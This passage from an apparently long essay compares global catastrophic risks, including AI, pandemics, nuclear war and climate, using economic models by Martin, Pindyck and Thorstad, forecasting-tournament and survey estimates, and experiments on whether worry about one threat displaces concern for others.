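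If η, which measures risk aversion, is 4, society should avert a climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. A climate catastrophe is rare and severe, and high risk aversion gives severe losses much more weight. Raising η to 4 nearly quadruples willingness to pay to avert a climate catastrophe but less than doubles it for bioterrorism. Research in finance and macroeconomics puts η between about 2 and 5, and Martin and Pindyck regard it as a choice for policymakers, so two governments with the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions about whether to avert a climate catastrophe.

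Background risk affects these figures too. With the same inputs and an η of 2, people would pay 15.9% to avert a mega-virus, but 12.5% if the other six dangers did not exist.

Martin and Pindyck stress that the inputs are rough. They had data from 196 countries on floods, storms and earthquakes, but for the other dangers they relied on a few writers' judgements and their own guesses. They average two estimates of the frequency of nuclear terrorism, one implying a 50% chance of an attack within ten years and the other 5%. They assume that averting a climate catastrophe would cost twice as much as complying with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on emissions, and that averting bioterrorism would cost the same as averting nuclear terrorism. They also keep the frequency of a climate catastrophe constant, although they expect it to rise. They leave out nuclear war and asteroids. The table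 shows how easily a plausible change in one assumption can reorder the list, but it is no basis for a climate policy.

### Survivors, small budgets and other limits

The model treats every loss as a fraction of consumption and assumes that people remain alive to bear it, so extinction doesn't fit. If η is above 1, treating extinction as the loss of all consumption would make the expected loss infinite, as in Weitzman's dismal theorem. To avoid this, Martin and Pindyck have to assume that near-total losses are sufficiently unlikely. Their own climate figures no longer meet that condition when η reaches 5.

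In a later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019), they add deaths to the model. They use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, and set it at seven times a person's lifetime consumption. The paper considers two threats, pandemics and deep recessions. If a pandemic about as deadly as the 1918 flu strikes every 50 years on average, people would pay around 10% of consumption to eliminate pandemics. With an η of 3, about 40% of that willingness to pay comes from the background risk of recessions. The simple rule for choosing the best set of catastrophes to avert no longer holds, because a catastrophe that kills divides the population into the living and the dead. A government would have to calculate welfare separately for each combination of catastrophes it could avert. Even in this version, some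 people survive every catastrophe.

If η is exactly 1 (logarithmic utility), the ordinary test works again. A government can judge each project separately and avert every danger for which willingness to pay exceeds the cost. This is because two effects of background risk cancel out: a poorer society has less to lose in the next catastrophe, but each unit it loses matters more, in exactly the same proportion.

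The ordinary test also works when the projects are small in total, not just individually. For example, if there are many dangers, and averting each one costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%, society should avert 17 of them if η is 2 but only six if η is 4.

Present spending on existential risk is far smaller than that. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, and the $1 billion or more that Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026 is about 0.001% of it. If governments spent $10 billion a year on each of ten dangers, the total would be about 0.1% of output. Even with an η of 4, that would raise the value of another unit of consumption by only 0.4%.

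A highly successful project can raise the benefit-cost ratio that other projects must meet, even if it costs little, because it removes some of the background risk. In the illustration with an η of 4, averting all seven dangers would mean any further project needed a benefit at least 5.4 times its cost. A cheap project worth 100 times its cost would still pass easily. The model therefore gives no reason at present to neglect engineered pandemics because someone else is working on AI. Those two causes compete because particular funders have limited budgets, not because prevention is making humanity noticeably poorer. Climate policy is different because deep emissions cuts may well cost several per cent of output.

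### When background risk lowers the value of safety

In the survival model, in which humanity must get through every danger, background risk has the opposite effect. Suppose a project removes a danger that has a 10% chance of ending humanity. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving all the other dangers, the project raises its overall chance of survival from 81% to 90%, a gain of nine percentage points. If the chance of surviving the others is only 50%, the project raises the overall chance from 45% to 50%, a gain of five points.

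The two models differ because Martin and Pindyck assume that the other catastrophes leave survivors, who are poorer and need more protection, while in the survival model nobody is left. The risk of a nuclear war that most people would survive is therefore a reason to pay more to prevent pandemics, whereas a risk of extinction from nuclear war makes preventing pandemics less valuable.

The philosopher David Thorstad uses this second effect to challenge work on existential risk. Many people who think that humanity is in great danger conclude that reducing the danger is overwhelmingly important. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) argues that the first belief usually undermines the second.

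He begins with a model from Toby Ord, in which every century of human existence is worth the same amount v and has the same chance r of ending in extinction. If humanity survives this century, it gains the century's value and the chance of further centuries, which together come to v/r. With an r of 20% that is five centuries' worth, and with an r of 0.1% it is a thousand. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f lowers the chance of extinction by f × r, so its value is

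f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving a risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk removes ten times as many percentage points as halving a 2% risk, but the future it protects is only a tenth as long. Both projects are worth half a century of human life, and no project that affects only this century can be worth more than one century.

A project that removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk is worth less when the risk is high. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 100 times as much when the risk per century is 0.2% as when it is 20%. The effect is stronger if later centuries are more valuable. Suppose the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the hundredth 100 times as much, and so on. Then removing a tenth of this century's risk, whatever its level, is worth 50v at a risk of 0.2% and 0.5v at 20%, where v is the value of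 this century.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies the idea to a published estimate for biosecurity. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would permanently reduce the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1% of its present level. On one of their three estimates of that risk, the programme would save a year of life for between $18 and $50. Thorstad recalculates the cost with all other existential risks included.

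| Total risk per century | Biological risk falls in every century | Biological risk falls in this century only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| 20% | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

If a programme reduces risk permanently, making the total risk 20 times as high makes each year of life about 400 times as expensive, because other dangers both shorten the future that the programme protects and leave fewer centuries in which it can help. Thorstad compares these costs with roughly $100 per year of life for the best global health charities. A donor choosing between the two might therefore prefer the charities, but many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so they would accept most of the costs in the table.

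### The time of perils

The main reply is that the risk may not stay high. According to what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, humanity has recently gained the power to destroy itself, but the risk will become very low once it learns to manage that power. Surviving this century could then lead to a very long future. The next table gives Thorstad's values for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the perilous period.

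| Risk per century afterwards | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The value is very large only if the peril is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should do a great deal to stay alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time left.

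If the perilous period is short, higher risk again strengthens the case for prevention. Most of the value then comes from reaching safety, and cutting the risk by a given fraction adds value proportional to r × (1 − r)^(N−1), where r is the risk per century and N is the number of perilous centuries. With two perilous centuries, the added value is about eight times as large at a risk of 20% as at 2%, and it keeps rising until the risk reaches 50%.

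Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. He thinks appeals to growing human wisdom are too vague to support a reduction of several hundredfold. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who think the risk is high blame new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the perilous period, which is one of the main reasons people give for expecting it to be short.

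His doubts are reasonable, but the claim that risk will stay high permanently also needs an argument. Humanity has existed for thousands of centuries. If the risk had always been 20% per century, the chance of surviving just 50 centuries would have been about one in 70,000. Anyone who believes the risk is 20% today must therefore think it rose recently, and it may either stay high or fall.

The reply also doesn't require confidence that the risk will fall. Suppose there is only a one in ten chance that the risk will fall to 0.01% after two centuries of peril, and that otherwise it will stay at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries of human life in expectation, nearly all of it from the optimistic case. A one in ten chance is much too large to dismiss as Pascalian, though people who are averse to making no difference may still discount it.

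Thorstad's argument matters less for choosing among extinction risks than for choosing between all of them and other causes. If the future is likely to be short, reducing this century's risk by a percentage point is worth less, by the same factor whether the risk comes from pandemics or AI. But the argument does affect how extinction compares with a catastrophe that leaves survivors. At a constant risk of 20% per century, extinction this century would eliminate about five centuries of human life in expectation, so a disaster that ruined the next two centuries would be nearly half as bad. At a constant risk of 0.1%, the same disaster would be only a five-hundredth as bad as extinction.

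### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments may be able to justify spending much more on global catastrophic risks without considering the distant future. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites Shulman and Thornley (2025), who defend standard cost-benefit analysis and argue that it already supports far more government spending on these risks. Their argument is consistent with Martin and Pindyck's warning about the same method, because the warning concerns projects that take a noticeable share of the economy. Governments could increase their spending many times over before reaching that point.

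A simple calculation shows how such an argument can work. U.S. regulators value a statistical life at roughly $9 million. If a programme lowered every American's chance of dying in a global catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points (one in 10,000), it would be worth $900 per person, or about $300 billion for a population of 330 million. This figure leaves out future generations and everyone in other countries. It doesn't depend on how long humanity will last, so Thorstad's argument hardly affects it.

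Martin and Pindyck warn that adding up the value of statistical lives exaggerates what a society would pay when many lives are at stake. By that method, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of 40 years of the country's output. This objection is serious when the choice is between certain death and survival, but it is weaker here because each person would pay a modest sum for a small reduction in risk. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from similar trades, such as accepting higher pay for a more dangerous job.

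Their own results also favour more spending. For the United States in 2018, willingness to pay to eliminate pandemics was about $1 trillion a year, while the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the country's main public health agency, was about $8 billion. The comparison is loose, since no budget could eliminate pandemics and the agency also does other work. But Martin and Pindyck found that willingness to pay was still 4% to 9% of consumption when they cut the value of a life to two or three times lifetime consumption. They also cite several studies that conclude governments could greatly reduce the risk for far less.

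The $300 billion figure is a ceiling on the cost of a programme that actually removes 0.01 percentage points of risk. For a danger with a 1% chance of killing everyone, this reduction is a hundredth of the risk. If the chance is one in a million, even removing the danger completely would be worth only $3 billion.

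## What surveys and official assessments say about which catastrophe is likeliest

Every model for dividing a budget among dangers starts from the probability of each one. Researchers can calculate few of these probabilities from past events, so they ask people for estimates, which differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest contest to collect such judgements, ran from June to October 2022. The main results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with an accurate record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The other 80 were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology.

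Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, where they debated their reasons and could revise their figures. The organisers paid for persuasive written arguments as well as accuracy. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for questions about the years after 2030. Participants also predicted how the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and were scored on the accuracy of those predictions. Hadshar reports that those who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, against 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. Nobody yet knows whether people who are good at predicting their colleagues' answers are also good at predicting the distant future.

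The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" includes the population falling below 5,000.

| Cause | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
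| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other non-human causes | 0.0043% | – | 0.05% | – |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were the most likely cause of a catastrophe, but AI the most likely cause of extinction. The experts thought AI was the most likely cause of both. The two groups differed most on the probability of extinction from engineered pathogens, by a factor of 100.

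The expert figures for that danger come from only seven people. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, explains that the organisers moved the worst pathogen questions from the main tournament to a separate survey because they feared that written arguments would give someone harmful ideas. The specialist figures in the table come from people judging the danger they work on, about 30 for AI and 13 for nuclear weapons. When Williams pools all the experts' estimates, biological extinction ranks below extinction from AI or nuclear weapons, as it does among superforecasters.

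The experts also had closer ties than the superforecasters to effective altruism, a movement that pays unusual attention to existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion did little to persuade either side. The participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 questions about the nearer future, so the next few years may not settle their disagreement.

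In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at one in six overall, including one in ten from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, one in 1,000 from nuclear war and one in 10,000 from natural pandemics. His estimates cover a longer period than the tournament's and also count permanent collapses that leave survivors. These differences explain some of the gap between the two sets of figures, but hardly a 300-fold difference for engineered pathogens.

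### Where the figures come from

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that base rates settled little on the nuclear questions. No nuclear event has killed a tenth of humanity, so the base rate could be zero in 77 years. If any hostile use counts, it is one or two in 77 years, depending on whether Hiroshima and Nagasaki are separate events. One team found that such choices changed its answer by a factor of ten or more.

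Some forecasters who started from a count of zero past events used the rule of three, a statistical shortcut in which the yearly chance of something that has not happened in n years is very probably below 3/n. For 77 years the limit is about 4% a year, which allows for anything from a negligible risk to near certainty by 2100.

Forecasting extinction from nuclear war also requires a judgement about nuclear winter. Some participants thought that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that even a global war would. The experts' median estimate is twice the superforecasters' for nuclear catastrophe but seven times theirs for nuclear extinction, which may mean that the groups disagree more about the consequences of a nuclear war than about its likelihood.

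The record for natural pandemics is longer. Several teams calculated that past outbreaks killing over 1% of humanity imply a 20% to 24% chance of another by 2100. Superforecasters gave a median of only 3.6% and biological experts 8%, mainly because of vaccines, antibiotics and better public health. Those are good reasons to go below the historical rate, but both groups guessed how far below it to go.

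### How accurate the forecasters have been

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants badly underestimated AI. They had forecast scores on three AI tests and the date when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that date a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

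The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but no better than a rule that extended current trends.

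The researchers also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their views about existential risk, so the early results are no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI to the experts' 3%. They are some reason to think the superforecasters' figure is too low. When asked after the tournament to assume that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070, a subgroup of superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. Forecasters who underestimated AI progress should presumably move some way towards 1%.

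In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback is slow and short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a three-year survey panel of AI experts. In May and June 2026, it asked them about catastrophes that would kill more than 10% of humanity under two scenarios for 2030. The first assumes slow progress, with AI as a capable assistant, and the second assumes rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers.

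| AI progress | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of all catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | about 30% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | about 67% |

A funder who expects slow AI progress would therefore treat AI as one large danger among several, while one who expects rapid progress would treat it as most of the danger. Because the earlier forecasters underestimated AI by so much, the rapid-progress case deserves more weight than they would have given it.

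Other surveys have asked different groups different questions. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the 1,321 who answered one version of the question gave a median of 5% for AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% for a similar question put to the audience of a public event at Harvard, but these people had chosen to attend an event on AI risk and are not representative of other groups. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

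*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. This isn't directly comparable with the panel's 1% by 2030, which was for the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). The experts thought that only five of the 24 risks would remain above 10% with practical precautions.

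### The American assessment

Governments have been slower to attempt a comparison. The United States Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022 with bipartisan support. The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, and then to develop strategies for managing it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there’s a problem* presents the Act as a blueprint for other countries.

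Willis and colleagues at the research institute RAND concluded in a 2024 assessment that overall global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising.

| Hazard | Next decade | Some of the evidence on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | Stable or falling | An object about 3 km across strikes every 10 million years or so |
| Supervolcanoes | Stable | One supereruption in roughly 15,000 years |
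| Severe pandemics | Rising | Strong evidence that natural outbreaks will increase, little on engineered ones |
| Climate change | Rising | Under a 1% chance of more than 4°C of warming |
| Nuclear war | Rising | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% |
| AI | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

They chose not to centre the report on probabilities because the evidence is thin. AI is new, supereruptions are rare, and the processes behind extreme climate change are poorly understood. They doubted that carefully structured surveys of experts would fix this, and thought that ranking such different processes by a single number would hide more than it revealed. Instead, they asked the same questions about every hazard: how it could unfold, what it would damage, what could be done and how good the evidence is.

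A step-by-step account of how a pandemic spreads shows officials where they could interrupt it, which a probability of 3% does not. But officials also have to divide a budget among the dangers, and any division implies some view of how those dangers compare. Nobody can check that view if the officials refuse to state their probabilities.

The assessment's numbers are rough, but they still allow some checking. One supereruption every 15,000 years implies about a 0.5% chance of one between 2022 and 2100. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from all non-human causes combined in that period at 0.05%. If both figures are right, at most one supereruption in ten would kill a tenth of humanity. Volcanologists can debate that claim more easily than whether supervolcanoes are a high priority.

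RAND's *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* covers the public's view of the same six hazards. A government that wants support for precautions needs to know how people perceive the dangers, but these perceptions are weak evidence of what will happen. In a survey run alongside the tournament, 478 college graduates gave a median probability of 2% for extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100, 27 times the superforecasters' figure.

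### How the question moves the answer

Some of the disagreement comes from the form of the question. Psychologists have found that people give a category a higher total probability when it is "unpacked" into named parts. In a study Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994, 120 Stanford students judged the causes of deaths in the United States. On average, students put the chance that someone had died of natural causes at 58%, but the separate averages for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

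People tend to underestimate possibilities that a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". For people who saw a version without several of the main branches, that figure should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. A survey of catastrophes that ends with "something else" probably underestimates the risks its designers forgot.

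Listing options also pulls answers towards an equal split, as Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in four studies published in 2003. In one example, asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, so answers drift towards one half. They drift towards one seventh if the question is which day will be the hottest, and how likely it is to be Sunday, because that wording suggests seven possibilities. Suppose people taking a catastrophe survey believe that a danger makes up 4% of the total risk, but answer halfway between their belief and an equal split. They will give it 27% on a list of two dangers and 10% on a list of six.

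These experiments used everyday questions, and the effect may not be as strong in specialists. In the tournament, superforecasters' medians for the named causes of extinction add up to 0.47%, compared with the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total, and the 1% also covers causes that nobody named, but there is no sign here that naming the causes inflated the sum.

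The survey of 24 AI risks is harder to interpret. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If a single disaster would count under all 18 headings, the chance could be as low as 10%. Many categories surely overlap, since a cyberattack might involve both a dangerous capability and human misuse.

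Results also depend on whether a survey gives respondents a list of threats. Rethink Priorities cites surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory in which people named threats to humanity in their own words. About 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. A survey that listed AI could easily get every respondent to give a percentage for it.

The largest effect on record comes from the units in which people are asked to answer. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction ("one in how many?") rather than a percentage, estimates fell by about six orders of magnitude. In the Forecasting Research Institute's online discussion, readers disagreed about whether the odds format or the accompanying examples of very rare events caused the drop. An institute staff member expected a smaller effect on experts, because most already had settled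 views, and on superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect one ten-thousandth as large could leave answers wrong by a factor of 100, so it would be worth asking experts both versions.

### Ten billion dollars under different estimates

A funder can see how much these disagreements matter by working out the best way to divide its budget under different sets of estimates. The table shows the best divisions of $10 billion among the three human-made dangers in the tournament, assuming that each $1 billion spent on a danger halves the remaining risk from it.

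| Estimates | AI | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction | $5.9 billion | $3.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Experts, extinction | $4.7 billion | $2.2 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | $5.8 billion | nothing | $4.2 billion |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | $3.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Experts, catastrophe | $4.2 billion | $3.6 billion | $2.2 billion |

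Ord rates the risk from AI 26 times as high as the superforecasters do, but under this rule both sets of estimates give it almost the same amount of money. If the budget is large enough to reach every danger, only the ratios between the risks matter, so someone who thinks everything ten times as dangerous would divide the money identically. This removes much of the disagreement, because tournament participants who rated one risk high tended to rate the others high too. Experts and superforecasters agree that extinction from AI is a little over five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. They disagree about engineered pathogens: superforecasters consider AI 38 times as likely as pathogens to cause extinction, while experts consider it only three times as likely.

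If the funder follows the superforecasters' extinction figures and the experts are right, the combined risk from the three dangers is 0.75%, when the best division would have left 0.35%. If the funder follows the experts and the superforecasters are right, the combined risk is 0.03% instead of 0.02%. The first mistake adds about 30 times as much risk as the second because the dangers are greater if the experts are right. A funder who trusts both groups equally should average their probabilities. This gives nearly the same division as the experts' figures, with $4.7 billion for AI, $2.3 billion for nuclear weapons and $3 billion for engineered pathogens.

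AI gets at least a third of the money in each row, and for extinction it should get the first $1.5 billion whichever estimates are right. Asteroids and volcanoes would get nothing from $10 billion under either Ord's estimates or the superforecasters'. A cheap project such as a telescope survey could still be worthwhile, since the rule assumes that all dangers cost the same to halve.

When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups of participants also gave AI the largest share. But when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these dangers, superforecasters ended up giving slightly more to nuclear war than to AI.

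How AI and nuclear weapons rank against each other depends on whether the funder cares mainly about extinction or also about catastrophes with survivors, which is a question of values that forecasters can't answer. So does the funding for natural pandemics. They would get nothing under the extinction figures, but superforecasters think they are more likely than engineered pandemics to kill a tenth of humanity. Factual uncertainty is greatest for the share going to engineered pathogens, which ranges from $0.6 billion to $4.2 billion. Published probabilities that these pathogens will cause extinction or existential catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 300, so a better estimate could change the division of funds more than another survey about AI could.

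## Experiments and observations on whether one worry displaces another

Surveys and official assessments that compare catastrophes also publicise them, which the psychologist Steven Pinker thinks can do harm. In a newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he argues that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety". Climate change and nuclear war are plainly real and will take immense effort to reduce. He fears that people will feel less urgency about them if they are listed with nanobots, murderous AI and other exotic dangers whose probabilities are tiny or unknown.

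His reason is that people are bad at judging small probabilities and go by how easily they can picture an event, so a vivid piece of science fiction may worry them as much as a real hazard. He adds that people who can imagine more disasters think it more likely that some disaster will happen, and he expects this to lead to fatalism. This second claim fits poorly with a fixed budget of anxiety, because if each new scenario makes people expect disaster more, a longer list should raise their total worry rather than divide the same amount among more dangers.

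Pinker's budget also combines attention, money and worry, which may behave differently. Attention has a hard limit, because a day has 24 hours and an evening news broadcast lasts half an hour. An agency with a fixed budget has limited money, but a household can give more to charity by spending less on restaurants. Worry has no obvious limit, since people can become more anxious about everything at once. Researchers have studied all three, and most who study worry ask whether a new crisis makes people care less about climate change.

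### Does worry run out or spread?

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that becoming more worried about one threat makes people less worried about others. The rival affect-generalization hypothesis is that worry spreads, so someone frightened by one threat sees more danger in others. Ekinci and Van Lange (2023), in *Lost in between crises*, trace the finite pool to a 1991 paper by Linville and Fischer, and affect generalization to a 1983 study by Johnson and Tversky.

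The early evidence for a finite pool of worry was thin. In 2004 Hansen and colleagues showed some Argentine farmers a forecast of a very dry spring and others a record of past seasons. Farmers who saw the forecast worried more about the climate and less about other risks, such as political uncertainty, but only 14 farmers took part. The share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009, as the financial crisis unfolded. Ekinci and Van Lange point out that changing signals from politicians could also explain the fall.

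### Headlines about AI

Some critics of AI safety make an argument like Pinker's, except that they think talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* cites a *Nature* editorial that makes this argument and critics in the *Washington Post* who complain of an obsession with one catastrophe and neglect of many others.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real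 headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in content.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
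| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read about existential risk became somewhat more concerned about it and, if anything, slightly more concerned about present harms too. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance after they corrected for testing so many. It did not reappear in Study 3, which was larger, with 4,800 participants compared with 3,000 in Study 2. The evidence that concern about present harms increased is also weak, since only the increase in Study 1 survived the correction.

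Participants spent only a few minutes with five headlines, so the experiments cannot show the effects of years of coverage. The control group read nothing, so the design also did not test the most direct form of displacement, in which existential headlines take newspaper space from other stories. Participants could give every danger the same high rating, whereas a legislator with time for one hearing has to choose a subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accordingly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

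The experiments also provide little evidence about Pinker's examples. Both kinds of harm in them came from AI, so alarm about one could easily spread to the other. Pinker's claim is about dangers as different as nanobots and nuclear war.

### A grim article and a £10 bonus

Ekinci and Van Lange tested threats with less in common. In May 2021 they had 402 British adults read either a bleak article about the Covid-19 pandemic or an article about the history of doors. The pandemic group then wrote a few lines about what worried them most about the pandemic, and the door group wrote about what they would look for in a new door. On a scale from 0 to 100, the pandemic group reported an average anxiety of 47, compared with 36 for the door group.

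Everyone then decided how much of a possible £10 bonus to give to a charity working on climate change. The two groups' average gifts differed by 5 pence. Given the margin of error, the true effect of reading about the pandemic could be anywhere from 56 pence less to 65 pence more, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. In a second experiment, 400 other people read the same articles and could give to a charity for refugees. Anxiety rose by about 16 points among the pandemic readers, but their gifts and intentions to help refugees again hardly differed from the other group's.

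The donations were real, since three participants in each experiment received the bonus, minus whatever they had promised to give. But the people who read about doors were also living through the pandemic, and the article could not remove that worry. Ekinci and Van Lange also suggest that both hypotheses might be true, with their effects cancelling out. Participants who felt personally closer to the pandemic gave more to both charities, which fits the idea that worry spreads, though these people may simply be more generous.

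Experiments on support for climate policy have given conflicting results. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) describes a large European study by Genschel and colleagues, in which people who read about climate policy together with Covid-19 or Russian aggression supported the policy less than people who read only about climate change. The study is unusually close to the situation Pinker fears because it presents several dangers together, although neither Covid-19 nor Russian aggression is an exotic threat. A German experiment by Rinscheid and Koos found that the war in Ukraine did not make people less willing to support climate action.

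### The pandemic as a natural experiment

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tracked surveys, tweets and news in the United States, Italy and China during the Covid-19 pandemic. As people paid more attention to Covid-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. Sisco and colleagues conclude that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

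An earlier presentation of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), describes about 15,000 survey responses from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, another 5,000 from a representative American sample, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. The changes in individuals were small. According to the supplement, a one-unit rise in the logarithm of daily cases went with a rise of 0.01 points in worry about climate change, a fall of 0.01 in how much people thought about it, and a rise of 0.06 in worry about the economy.

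In weeks when Covid-19 got more attention on Twitter and in the news, climate change and terrorism got less, but the economy and unemployment got more. Lockdowns were closing businesses, so stories about the virus were often also about jobs. A new danger may therefore draw attention away from unrelated dangers and toward related ones. If so, news of a laboratory leak might help efforts to prevent engineered pandemics and hurt efforts to prevent asteroid impacts.

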